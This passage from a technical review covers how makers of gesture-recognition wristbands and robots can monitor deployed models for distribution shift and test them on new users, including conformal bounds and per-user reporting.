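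Their monitor is for models that keep adapting to unlabelled data during use. After each update, it sets a new confidence threshold by running the adapted model on 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment. On ImageNet photographs with the strongest noise they tested, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 batches of images for every adapted model. It raised no alarm on ordinary photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the limit.

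In another test, Schirmer and colleagues deliberately made a model adapt too fast, until it gave every image the same label. The monitor detected the failure shortly afterwards. Such a monitor could be valuable for a gesture band, since one adaptation method in the two-day study of grasps caused a similar collapse.

When the model did not adapt, the threshold stayed fixed, so the assumption failed throughout the strongest-noise test. Confidence was also a poor signal for methods that adapt only the final layer, and the alarm failed under severe shifts. Distance to the nearest class reference point worked better in those cases. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires the labels that the monitor is meant to work without.

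New wearers could easily violate this assumption, because the band may read their gestures correctly but with low confidence. If the share of gestures flagged but read correctly rose from 4% to 24%, the monitor would report an error rate of at least 26% when the true rate could still be 6%. The monitor may also flag nothing when the band confidently misreads a buyer's pinches as fists.

### Correcting synthetic labels with a few true ones

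A few true labels can remove the need for this assumption. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label the unlabelled inputs, then use a small labelled sample to correct the result:

estimated risk = risk on unlabelled inputs using synthetic labels + (true risk − risk using synthetic labels, both on the labelled sample)

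For example, a larger model on the wearer's phone might label 1,000 windows, and its labels might differ from the band's on 12% of them. On 50 windows with true labels, the band's error rate is 20% measured against the true labels but 14% measured against the larger model's. Adding this six-point difference to the 12% gives an estimated error rate of 18%.

The estimate is right on average even if the synthetic labels are poor, because the labelled sample measures their bias. Good synthetic labels also make the estimate less variable, since the correction then depends on only a few disagreements with the true labels. Zhang and colleagues use only earlier data to adjust how heavily the estimate relies on the synthetic labels. They then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule and get the same kind of guarantee.

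In the main image test, noise gradually increased while the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true running risk crossed the limit at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at step 800. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor, which used only unlabelled images, never raised an alarm. Another test measured errors in the model's stated probabilities and used the model's own synthetic labels. The corresponding alarms came at steps 760 and 790.

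The improvement is useful but modest, and the tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many makers would find too high. Better synthetic labels helped more. In a question-answering test, the alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

### Where could gesture labels come from?

The prediction-powered method assumes that the labelled inputs are a random sample of current ones. A wristband's maker would find this hard to arrange.

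Undo actions provide labels without interrupting the wearer. If someone cancels a command immediately, the band probably misread the movement. But people also change their minds, and they don't undo every mistake. Suppose the band misreads 20% of gestures, and the wearer undoes half of the resulting commands and 2% of the correct ones. The undo rate is 11.6%. If the wearer later tires of this and undoes only a quarter of the mistakes, the undo rate falls to 6.6% and the band appears to have improved, although it still misreads 20% of gestures.

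Undo actions also don't reveal gestures that the band failed to detect, because those gestures produce no command to cancel. A user quickly repeating the same movement could reveal some of these failures.

Short prompts give more reliable labels. The band could prompt the wearer to make a fist and check whether it classifies the gesture correctly. Prompts should come at random times, because sending them only when confidence is low would exaggerate the error rate. Wearers may still ignore prompts while driving or carrying shopping, which could be when the band works worst. When prompted, they may also gesture more slowly and deliberately than usual, which lowered accuracy in the large armband study. Prompts for known gestures cannot measure how often the band registers an unknown movement as a command.

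At 12 answered prompts a day, collecting the 115 labels needed to confirm an error rate of 30% would take about ten days, and collecting the 2,520 needed for an error rate of 20% would take seven months. Pooling labels from many wearers would be faster, but the resulting error rate would be an average and could hide a wearer for whom the band has stopped working.

### Robots that check a proved performance bound

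Robots can sometimes measure their own failures. An arm can use a camera or force sensor to tell whether it has lifted an object, and a drone can measure how close it came to an obstacle. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) uses such measurements to detect when a robot's surroundings have become harder than those it trained in.

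The first step is to use PAC-Bayes theory to prove an upper bound on a control policy's average cost in the training distribution, where 0 is complete success and 1 is complete failure. The developer chooses a probability distribution over policies, adjusts it using training environments and draws one policy to deploy. The bound is the policy's average training cost plus a penalty, which grows as training moves the distribution over policies further from its starting point and shrinks as the number of training environments increases.

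The robot then tries n new environments. One version of the detector raises an alarm if

average new cost − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)) > proved bound

where δ′ is the allowed probability that the left-hand side exceeds the true average cost. For grasping mugs, Farid and colleagues proved a bound of 10%, with a 1% chance that it was wrong. Setting δ′ to 4% limits false alarms to 5% in total. With ten attempts, the subtracted margin is 40 points, so the arm has to fail at least six times.

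Farid and colleagues trained a policy to grasp simulated mugs and then gave it bowls. The detector raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. It also responded when they spread the mugs over a wider area and grasps began to fail more often. The formal limit on false alarms applies to a batch whose size is fixed in advance. Checking after every grasp makes a false alarm more likely, as repeating a 5% test every minute does, and they leave continuous monitoring to future work.

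The drone experiments show most clearly why measuring cost can be more useful than measuring unfamiliarity. In one simulated setting, the drone faced four randomly placed obstacles, and its average cost was almost the same as in training. Maximum softmax probability flagged 100% of the test batches and maximum logit flagged 98.6%, but Farid and colleagues' method flagged only 0.1%. Their method ignores harmless changes because it uses only the cost.

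Costs can also reveal a danger that the policy's input does not show. Farid and colleagues used a fan to create wind of up to about 5 metres per second around a real drone. Its policy received only depth images, which do not show wind. The detector raised an alarm at the highest wind speed because the drone flew closer to obstacles. When the researchers made the real obstacle courses harder by narrowing the gaps, the detector reached only 81% confidence after ten flights, short of the 95% it needed.

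The drawback is that the monitor can warn only after failures have happened. Six failed grasps or a misread gesture that skips a song may do little harm, but six collisions could destroy a drone, and a misread gesture that starts a machine could be dangerous. Farid and colleagues suggest predicting how well the robot will perform before it acts. Such a monitor could warn earlier, but its guarantee would depend on the predictions remaining accurate in the new environment. Unlabelled monitoring similarly depends on how well its flags match real mistakes.

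## Testing a detector on users and settings it has not seen

Monitoring measures how well a band works after people have bought it, but before release the maker has to estimate this from recordings. The estimate will be too high if the test recordings resemble the training data more closely than buyers' signals do.

### How random splits leak identity

Many studies cut their recordings into windows and put a random share in the test set. The same people then appear in both the training and test sets, and so do neighbouring moments of the same movement. If 10% of the windows go into the test set, a test window has a 99% chance (1 − 0.1²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set. *Too Good To Be True* (2023) points out that when windows overlap, a classifier can memorise signals that reappear in the test set.

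In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab (2019) tested four classifiers on motion-sensor data from 17 people doing 33 fitness exercises, first on randomly chosen windows of the data and then on people left out of training. The random split inflated the scores of the two best classifiers, nearest-neighbour and a decision tree, by about 10%, or 16% with overlapping windows. On a scale where 1 is perfect, nearest-neighbour scored above 0.96 with the random split but no more than 0.89 on new people.

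The other two classifiers scored about the same either way, probably because they store only a few summary numbers for each exercise and cannot memorise individual windows. A nearest-neighbour classifier can match a test window to one from the same person a moment earlier. In these experiments, consecutive five-second windows shared 4.8 seconds of signal.

The same leak would inflate the test results of a detector that uses nearest-neighbour distance as its unfamiliarity score. Known gestures in the test would lie very close to stored examples, so the detector would appear to separate them from unknown movements better than it would for a buyer. A threshold set on those test windows would also reject too many of the buyer's valid gestures.

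Random splits still appear in gesture research. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) examines a study that recorded six people and put a random 10% of the samples in the test set. Holding out one person would remove about 17% of the data, so the test set must have included people who were also in the training set. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (2026) concludes that this overlap is the most plausible explanation for the study's results. The published accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the recogniser would work for someone it was not trained on.

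### A test design, step by step

A maker with 300 volunteers could avoid these problems as follows:

1. Divide the people before cutting their recordings into windows. For example, use 200 people for training, 50 for choosing the score and setting the threshold, and 50 for the final test. Calculate the constants that rescale the signal from the training group alone.
2. Record several sessions from each person in the training group, and ask them to take the band off in between. Keep one whole session per person out of training, to test the band on familiar users.
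3. Keep at least one place and one device for the final test, such as a room that no radar recording has used or a different band size.
4. Divide the unknown movements by kind. Typing and finger snaps might go into training and cooking into threshold setting, with gardening kept for the final test.
5. Change one condition at a time before changing them all together. If every new user also sits in a new room, nobody can tell which change caused the errors.
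6. Fix the network, the score and the threshold, then run the final test once.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same rule to unknown images in the OpenOOD benchmark, where no unknown class used for training or tuning appears in the final test. The first version broke this rule by letting some detectors train on the classes they later had to recognise as unknown, which turned the test into ordinary classification.

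Even careful researchers can let test data influence their choices. In *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?*, Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) divided the 612 people in the EMG-EPN612 armband dataset into 306 for training, 26 for tuning and 280 for testing. They state that they made all their choices using the 26 tuning participants, but they selected their network by comparing seven designs on the 280 test participants. This probably raised the chosen network's score very little, because there were few designs and many people, but choosing among hundreds of detectors on ten people could raise the score a lot.

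The winning network classified 79.3% of windows correctly for the 280 test users, but 71.3% for 16 new people in the researchers' own laboratory. The difference is about 2.6 times the standard error for 16 people, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Gestures from held-out users in the same dataset can therefore be easier to classify than those from people in another laboratory, even with the same model of armband.

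A change in how a device is worn can reduce accuracy more than a new user does. Kunwar, Borar and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and Deployable Gesture Recognition for Smartwatches*, cite an earlier study in which accuracy fell from 95% to 88% for a new user, but to 75% when users loosened the watch strap. The team therefore recorded 24 people with the strap tight and then two notches looser, while sitting, standing and walking. Participants followed exact instructions in some trials and gestured in their own way in others. They also made everyday movements that might trigger the recogniser by mistake.

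The resulting network exceeded 98% accuracy across changes of user and situation. But its training data covered both strap settings, so a loose strap was not new to the network. The result supports collecting varied data, but a maker would still need to test a change missing from the training data. Test participants should also get no more help than a buyer would.

### Known and unknown gestures, familiar and new users

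To find out what a detector responds to, the maker needs known and unknown movements from both familiar and new users. Suppose two detectors, A and B, flag the following invented shares of windows:

| | Familiar users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Known gestures | A 5%, B 5% | A 8%, B 60% |
| Unknown movements | A 80%, B 25% | A 80%, B 85% |

Detector B responds mainly to new people. But if the maker tests only on familiar users' known gestures and new users' unknown movements, B looks slightly better than A. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, B catches 85% of the unknown movements and A catches 80%. A maker could easily end up with this test by using its own volunteers for the known gestures and a public dataset of everyday activities for the unknown movements.

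A single AUROC can hide the same fault. Suppose a score depends only on whether the wearer is new, familiar users supply 90% of the known gestures, and new users supply 90% of the unknown movements. In 81% of pairs, the known gesture comes from a familiar user and the unknown movement from a new one, so the score ranks them correctly. In another 18%, both come from the same kind of user and the scores tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is 81% + 9% = 90%, even though the score ignores the movement.

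The mix of users who supply the known gestures also affects the score. If a detector has an AUROC of 90% against familiar users' gestures and 50% against new users' gestures, a test with nine gestures from familiar users for every one from a new user gives 86%. An even mix gives 70%, but the relevant figure for a band sold to new users is 50%.

The maker should therefore calculate the AUROC separately for new users, preferably by comparing each person's known gestures with the same person's unknown movements and then averaging over people. This removes differences between people from the comparison. The average can be high even if no single threshold suits everyone, since a detector could separate known gestures from unknown movements perfectly for each person but at very different score levels. The maker should also measure the false-alarm and miss rates at the threshold the band will use.

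Many gesture studies cover only part of this table. For example, EMGBench's tests on unseen people do not require a model to reject unknown movements.

### Full-spectrum benchmarks

A full-spectrum image benchmark similarly tests whether a detector merely flags unusual versions of known classes. It adds altered images of these classes to the inputs that the detector should accept, and leaves the images of unknown classes unchanged. For the added images, OpenOOD uses photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, pictures in different styles, and newly collected photographs of the known classes.

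*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows why the older tests were inadequate. The paper tests a score based on simple statistics from a network's early layers, designed to measure changes in style rather than new classes. On an older benchmark with handwritten digits as the known classes, this score beat all the previous methods and was almost perfect. Like detector B, it did well by measuring something other than whether a class was new.

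The next table compares standard and full-spectrum test results on ImageNet-200. The standard results come from Zhang and colleagues, and the full-spectrum results come from Guglielmo and Masana's 2026 paper.

| Score | Standard test | Full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 87.4 | 61.4 |
| Energy | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | **88.5** | 62.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 85.9 | 63.4 |
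| ViM | 86.2 | **64.4** |
| GRAM | 69.8 | 63.7 |

*AUROC in percent, averaged over the same five collections of unknown images.*

GRAM came far behind the others in the standard test but second among these six in the full-spectrum test. Choosing a detector by its standard result could therefore rule out one that handles altered images relatively well. Energy, ViM and nearest-neighbour distance all fell below 50% on SSB-hard, the unknown collection whose classes most resemble the known ones. This means that, more often than not, they gave altered images of known classes higher unfamiliarity scores than images of unknown classes.

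Newer methods have not solved the problem. Guglielmo and Masana's rank-based method performed about as well as similar methods in the full-spectrum tests. The best of these methods was ASH, which removes the smaller features before computing the energy score.

By contrast, the tests in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reward detectors for flagging covariate shifts. A full-spectrum benchmark would lower a detector's score for doing this.

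Yang and colleagues describe a compromise, a failure-detection test that penalises a detector for flagging an altered image only if the classifier labelled it correctly. Suppose new users make 1,000 known gestures, and the band reads 850 correctly and misreads 150. If the detector flags 68 of the correct readings and 75 of the misreadings, a full-spectrum test counts all 143 as false alarms, a rate of 14.3%. Counting the two groups separately shows that the detector rejects only 8% of correct readings and prevents half of the wrong commands.

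### New users of motion sensors

Al Haddad and colleagues tested UAC, their smartwatch recogniser, on people in its training data and on people who were not. They used three public datasets, which mostly contain everyday activities such as walking, typing and drinking rather than commands. The sensor was on the wrist in two datasets and on the hip in the third, USC-HAD.

They also measured calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model classifies 100 gestures with 90% confidence each and gets 80 right, the gap is ten percentage points. The expected calibration error averages such gaps over all confidence levels.

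| Dataset | People | Activities | Accuracy, familiar / new people | Calibration error, familiar / new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISDM | 51 | 18 | 98% / 75% | 5.7 / 10.3 |
| SAMoSA | 20 | 26 | 97% / 51% | 11.3 / 6.3 |
| USC-HAD | 14 | 12 | 95% / 77% | 4.0 / 9.0 |

*Calibration errors in percentage points. Other tables in the paper give 53% for new people in SAMoSA.*

UAC uses one network to predict both the logits and their uncertainty. It then draws 100 random sets of logits from the predicted distribution and averages their softmax probabilities, which lowers the confidence when the uncertainty is high. Finally, it combines the probabilities from several windows of the same recording, giving more weight to windows with clearer predictions.

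For new people in WISDM, UAC was 75% accurate, with a calibration error of 10.3 points. Temperature scaling, a common method that divides all the logits by one constant, was 64% accurate, with a calibration error of 15.7 points.

A model can be better calibrated on new people even when it is less accurate on them. In SAMoSA, UAC was right only about half the time for new people, yet its predicted probabilities matched its actual accuracy more closely than they did for familiar people. This is probably because averaging several windows lowers the model's confidence, which reduced overconfidence on new people but made the model underconfident on familiar people, whom it nearly always classified correctly. Well-calibrated probabilities would at least let a device ask the user for a repeat when confidence was low.

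The average can still hide large errors for individuals. If a model is 15 points overconfident for one person and 15 points underconfident for another, their pooled predictions may look perfectly calibrated. Al Haddad and colleagues held out about a fifth of the people for each test on new users, which is only about three in USC-HAD. They also did not test activities outside the training classes, so the results do not show whether UAC would reject an unknown movement.

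### Gloves, clutter and extra hands

Camera-based systems face similar changes in workplaces. Jalayer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Human-Hand Segmentation on In-Distribution and Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks to mark which pixels in an image belong to a hand. They tested the networks on 320 images of one or two people working beside a robot arm. The images contained up to four hands, some gloved, against plain or cluttered backgrounds.

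For each of four training datasets, they built an ensemble of four networks. They measured overlap, the area that both the prediction and the true outline cover divided by the area that either covers, so 1 is perfect. They also measured the uncertainty of the prediction on the true hand pixels. It ranges from 0 to 0.69, the value for a 50:50 guess. Two of the ensembles gave these results on cluttered backgrounds:

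| Test images | Everyday training images (EgoHands), overlap / uncertainty | Industrial training images (HAGS), overlap / uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One person, bare hands | 0.361 / 0.223 | 0.479 / 0.283 |
| One person, gloves | 0.184 / 0.211 | 0.465 / 0.272 |
| Two people, bare hands | 0.306 / 0.278 | 0.362 / 0.348 |
| Two people, rare gestures | 0.052 / 0.231 | 0.238 / 0.417 |
| Motion blur | 0.103 / 0.126 | 0.278 / 0.292 |

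Gloves halved the overlap for the EgoHands ensemble but barely affected the HAGS ensemble, whose training images included gloves. Clutter lowered overlap by only about 0.02 for both. Rare gestures, such as interlocked fingers, were difficult for every ensemble.

With motion blur, the EgoHands ensemble labelled most of the hand area as background, yet its uncertainty fell from 0.223 to 0.126. A robot that slowed down only when uncertainty was high would not have slowed down for these hands. The HAGS ensemble's uncertainty rose for rare gestures, as a useful detector's should, but hardly rose for blurred hands.

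A deployed system could not use even this signal, because measuring uncertainty on the true hand pixels requires knowing where the hands are. Averaged over the whole image, the HAGS ensemble's uncertainty was 0.195 for one person with bare hands and 0.196 for rare gestures. Hands fill too little of the image to change the average much.

Jalayer and colleagues label images of one bare-handed person as in-distribution for all four ensembles. That label is doubtful, because the room, camera and robot had all changed, and overlap was below 0.5 on these images after exceeding 0.80 on validation images from the training datasets. The difference in cameras also confounds the comparison between EgoHands and HAGS, since the researchers tested EgoHands on images from a head-mounted camera and HAGS on images from a fixed one.

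### Do offline scores predict performance in use?

All these tests use recordings, but a wearer who sees a mistake can change the next movement. Hariri and colleagues used a closed-loop cursor task to test how much this matters. Sixteen people wearing a Myo armband moved a cursor by opening or closing the hand and bending the wrist. They had eight seconds to reach each target and had to hold the cursor there for 0.75 seconds.

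Each participant tried nine controllers in random order, without knowing which was active. Six were generic, trained on data from 306 other people and used without calibration. The other three used labelled gestures from the participant. The offline test measured accuracy on a separate repetition of each gesture from the same session.

| Controller | Offline accuracy | Targets reached | Path efficiency |
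|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, standard training | 71.3% | 65.1% | 63.8% |
| Generic, starts and ends of gestures removed from training data | 72.7% | **72.7%** | 64.2% |
| Generic, rescales signals during use | 59.9% | 69.4% | **65.0%** |
| Generic, fine-tuned on one repetition | 84.4% | 68.2% | 58.3% |
| Generic, fine-tuned on five repetitions | **90.6%** | 67.2% | 59.7% |

*Path efficiency is the straight-line distance as a share of the distance travelled. Bold marks the highest value among these five controllers.*

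Offline scores did not predict how many targets people reached. The rank correlation across the nine controllers was −0.27, not significantly different from zero, and the median correlation within participants was 0.08. People for whom the controllers were more accurate offline did not reach significantly more targets either. Each of the six generic controllers produced straighter paths than any of the three calibrated ones.

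One likely reason is that the offline test was easier for the calibrated controllers, because they had trained on data from the same person, in the same session, following the same prompts. Hariri and colleagues suggest that this training made them sensitive to changes in effort and posture when someone pursues a target. The researchers had also used the test repetition to decide when to stop training the calibrated controllers, which probably raised their offline scores.

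Offline tests can also underrate a controller that adapts to its wearer. The controller that rescales signals keeps a running average of the signal, but the test recording began with three seconds of rest, so the average mostly reflected a resting arm. This made its offline accuracy poor, though it did about as well as the other controllers when people used it. A detector that adapts to its wearer needs a test recording with a realistic order of activities.

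Offline accuracy may still predict performance among the generic controllers. The study could not test this because five of the six had offline accuracies within two percentage points of one another. The two groups also used different rules to convert muscle activity into cursor speed, although the difference in path efficiency remained after an adjustment for speed. The study did not involve rejecting unknown movements, so the effect of a detector remains untested. For example, a wearer might repeat a rejected gesture more forcefully and raise its score further, which only a test with a live detector could measure.

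### From error rates to false alarms per day

A small error rate can produce many mistakes in a device that runs all day. If a band checks one window per second and raises a false alarm on 1% of them, the wearer gets 576 false alarms in a 16-hour day. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 3,600, or about 0.03%.

When unknown inputs are rare, most alarms are false, as in the earlier example of testing a day's recordings together. If 1% of inputs are unknown, a detector that catches 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate flags 95 unknown inputs and 495 known ones in every 10,000, so only 16% of its alarms are correct.

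On a wristband, unknown movements may be far more common than commands. If only 1% of windows contain a known gesture, a detector that accepts 95% of known gestures and 5% of other movements would produce 95 real commands and 495 false ones in every 10,000 windows. For 90% of the commands to be real, it would have to accept no more than about 0.1% of other movements.

In *Enabling Hand Gesture Customization on Wrist-Worn Devices*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2022) recorded 512 people wearing an Apple Watch and held out 40% of them for testing. Their model recognised four clenching and pinching gestures with 95.7% accuracy on the held-out users. On everyday activity without gestures, it produced 0.6 false positives an hour, or about ten in a 16-hour day.

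The software checked a one-second window eight times a second and required three or four matching results in a row before reporting a gesture. This rule helped greatly, since only 74.8% of individual windows were classified correctly. Neighbouring windows share most of their signal and tend to be wrong together, so the rule's effect on false positives is hard to calculate from the error rate for single windows. The maker has to measure false positives per hour directly.

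The 0.6 figure also has limits. The researchers collected 60 hours of activity without gestures. If 40% of it was used for testing, the figure is based on about 14 false positives. Most participants only walked, typed or used a phone, while 12 people did a wider range of activities, such as brushing teeth, showering and driving. The training data also included the same kinds of activity from other people, so the rate could be higher for an activity the model had never seen.

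Newer results are hard to compare with this rate. Al Haddad and colleagues report accuracy and calibration, and Hariri and colleagues report targets reached, but neither group reports false positives per hour. The 2024 armband study allows a rough comparison. Its network confidently gave 85% of untrained gestures a known label, so a wearer who made just one such gesture an hour would get about 0.85 false commands an hour, more than Xu and colleagues measured. Unlike the watch model, that network was trained without examples of everyday movements other than rest.

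### Reporting results by user

An average over all windows gives the most weight to people with the most recordings and hides the people for whom the band fails. The maker should calculate accuracy, false alarms and misses for each person, then publish the spread as well as the average. The armband study's average of 93.0%, for example, included one user at 43.9%.

The worst user's score is usually lower in a larger test, because the worst of ten people represents roughly the bottom 9% of users, while the worst of 100 represents roughly the bottom 1%. A fairer comparison between studies would use a fixed point, such as the accuracy that 90% of users exceed, or the share of users with more than one false command an hour.

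Uncertainty estimates should also reflect the number of people tested. Hariri and colleagues' most successful controller reached 72.7% of targets, with a standard deviation of 25.5 percentage points between participants. Treating all 576 attempts as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 76%. The interval calculated from the 16 participants' averages is about 59% to 86%, and thousands more attempts by the same people would barely narrow it.

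For more complicated measures, such as AUROC, the maker can use a bootstrap over users. The maker draws people at random from the test group, with replacement, until the new group is as large as the original, then computes the measure on all of their windows, counting anyone drawn twice as two people. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies with the choice of people. With only a handful of users, the bootstrap is unreliable and an exact confidence bound is safer.

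Reliable results for a particular group also require enough people from that group. If 4% of volunteers are left-handed, as in the armband dataset, a random test group of 50 will include about two left-handed people. The maker would need to recruit more to estimate reliably how well the band works for them.

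## Bounds on errors for the next user or place

Test results describe the people who took part. To make a claim about later buyers, the maker needs a bound, a limit on the error that holds with a stated probability under stated assumptions.

### When no tested user has a problem

Suppose a maker defines a failure in advance, such as more than one false command an hour during a day of use, and none of n tested users has it. If a share q of all buyers would have this failure and the maker chose the users at random, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q that makes this chance 5%:

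q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Users tested, none with the failure | 95% upper bound on the share of buyers who would have it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The same arithmetic applies to dangerous situations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that catching 30 out of 30 of them does not prove that a warning system misses fewer than 5% of them.

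A single failure weakens the bound, so the maker has to test more users to reach the same conclusion. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of buyers would have the problem takes 59 users if none of them has it, but 93 if one does. Checking several kinds of failure also takes more users. For ten such bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs 99.5% confidence, which raises the requirement with no failures from 59 users to 104.

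The formula also bounds the share of people who would do worse than the worst result in a test. In the armband study, the lowest accuracy among the 306 held-out people was 43.9%, so with 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of people from the same population would score lower. The 43.9% threshold did not have to be chosen in advance, because the bound applies to whatever the worst result turns out to be.

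### Volunteers are not a random sample

The formula assumes that every buyer was equally likely to take part, which is rarely true when testers volunteer. People who like gadgets are more likely to sign up, and people who struggle with the band may drop out before the test ends, so the test may miss the failures that the maker is looking for.

Suppose 10% of buyers have weak muscle signals and the band fails for half of them, or 5% of all buyers. A random sample of 59 buyers would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. But if only 1% of volunteers have weak signals, a test of 59 volunteers would show no failures 74% of the time, and the maker would wrongly conclude that the band fails for fewer than 5% of buyers.

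Inviting random buyers from the sales records would help, but some will decline. If 30% would decline, testing 59 who accept and finding no failures bounds the failure rate at 5% only among buyers who would accept. In the worst case, the band fails for everyone who declines, so the bound for all buyers is 30% + 70% × 5% = 33.5%. A lower figure requires an assumption about how often the band fails for buyers who decline.

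### Many gestures from a few people

A maker with 30 volunteers could easily record 1,000 gestures from each, but 30,000 gestures from 30 people contain much less information than 30,000 gestures from different people. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of gestures per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of two gestures by the same person. If ρ is 0, results vary no more between people than chance would produce. If ρ is 1, the band reads either all or none of a person's gestures correctly.

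With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.1, or about 101, so the 30,000 gestures provide about as much information as 297 independent ones. This correlation is not extreme. If the band misreads 10% of gestures on average, users' error rates have a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points.

| People | Gestures from each | Total gestures | Equivalent independent gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
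| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 30,000 | 297 |
| 300 | 10 | 3,000 | 1,579 |

At this correlation, gestures from 30 people are equivalent to at most 300 independent gestures, however many each person makes. The standard error for a 10% error rate is therefore about 1.7 percentage points, ten times the 0.17 points that results from treating every gesture as independent.

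The correlation can be higher in practice. In the closed-loop test with 16 armband wearers, the spread between participants implies a correlation of about 0.3 and a design effect of about 12. The 576 attempts to reach a target with the best controller therefore provide about as much information as 49 independent attempts.

The equivalent sample of 297 applies to the average error rate. For estimating the share of buyers for whom the band would fail, the maker has 30 observations, and the upper bound after no failures is still 9.5%.

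### Hierarchical conformal prediction

Drawing one gesture from each person gives a valid conformal threshold but discards most of the data. Hierarchical conformal prediction, the method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, keeps all the gestures while counting each person equally. With K calibration users, it works as follows:

1. Give each calibration user a weight of 1/(K + 1) and divide it equally among that user's gestures. Someone who made 500 gestures then counts as much as someone who made 50.
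2. Give the remaining 1/(K + 1) to an infinite score, which stands in for the new user.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which the scores above it have a total weight of at most α.

The band flags a gesture if its score is above the threshold. The probability of flagging a new user's known gesture is then at most α, provided that users are exchangeable and gestures are exchangeable within each user.

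To see why, suppose the maker had the new user's scores and gave all K + 1 users equal weight. The new gesture's score would be like a random draw from this weighted collection, so it would exceed a threshold set on the whole collection with probability at most α. The maker does not have those scores, but replacing them with infinity can only raise the threshold and make false alarms less likely.

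The infinite score uses up part of the 5% allowance:

| Calibration users | Weight of the infinite score | Threshold for α = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | Infinite, so the band never flags anything |
| 19 | 5% | The highest calibration score |
| 39 | 2.5% | Scores above it may have one user's total weight |
| 99 | 1% | Scores above it may have four users' total weight |

With fewer than 19 calibration users, a 95% guarantee is true but uninformative. The method can also produce a list of gestures that has at least a 95% chance of containing the correct one, but with fewer than 19 users the list contains every gesture.

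An older method from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* leaves out the infinite score, and its guarantee holds only as the number of groups grows without limit. In a simulation with ten calibration groups and a target of 80%, its ranges contained the true value 76.6% of the time, compared with 85.5% for hierarchical conformal prediction. With 50 groups, the figures were 79.5% and 81.3%.

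As with a personal threshold, the guarantee can fail if volunteers recorded only one session and a buyer's signals change in later ones.

### Using a buyer's first few gestures

When a buyer performs some requested gestures during setup, the maker gets information about that person that the method above cannot use. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to use it.

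A buyer who has made 15 gestures is not exchangeable with volunteers who made 21 each, so Mallick and colleagues pick one volunteer at random as a "donor" and assume that the buyer will eventually make as many gestures as the donor did. They remove the donor's data from the calibration set. They then use half of the buyer's gestures to help adapt the model to the buyer, and adapt it to each remaining volunteer in the same way. They add the scores for the rest of the buyer's gestures to the calibration scores, so only the gestures that the buyer has not yet made receive an infinite score.

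In a simulation with ten groups of 21 observations, including the donor, the infinite score has a weight of 10% before the new group supplies any data. After 14 observations from the new group, the weight is low enough for a 95% guarantee to be informative, although ten groups are too few for the ordinary hierarchical method. After 15 observations, the weight is 4.3%.

Mallick and colleagues also predicted the incomes of foreign-born workers in areas of California. In each of 1,000 trials, they used data from 20 areas to predict one person's income in another area, with a target of 90%.

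| Labelled observations from the new area | Average width of the predicted range | Ranges containing the true income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $523,195 | 98.3% |
| 5 | $315,773 | 97.0% |
| 10 | $247,714 | 96.3% |
| 15 | $200,557 | 95.0% |
| 20 | $174,906 | 93.8% |

The ordinary hierarchical method produced ranges with an average width of $531,277, regardless of the data available from the new area. A conformal method that used only the 20 observations from the new area produced an average width of $211,223, but with 15 or fewer observations its range was infinite.

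The guarantee requires that groups be exchangeable, that a group's size be unrelated to how its members behave, and that observations within a group be independent draws from one distribution. For a wristband, the second assumption fails if people stop recording early because the band works badly for them. The third fails if buyers make careful gestures during setup and hurried ones later.

The amount of data from each volunteer also matters. If ten volunteers made 1,000 gestures each, 15 gestures from the buyer would lower the weight of the infinite score only from 10% to 9.9%. Keeping only 16 random gestures from each volunteer would lower it to 1.1%. Mallick and colleagues did not test the method on gestures, so it is unknown how much it would help a wristband.

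### Averages and individual users

Both hierarchical methods limit the average error over new users. Luo and colleagues explain that a driver can rely on such an average, because most drivers face at most one collision and care about the chance that the system misses it. A company with a large fleet also has to worry that many warnings could fail together, which a limit on the average does not prevent.

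Unlike the driver, a wristband buyer makes thousands of gestures and lives with one personal error rate, so a limit on each person's own rate would be much more useful. But when cases vary continuously, as people do, then without further assumptions no method can guarantee such a limit with a finite range.

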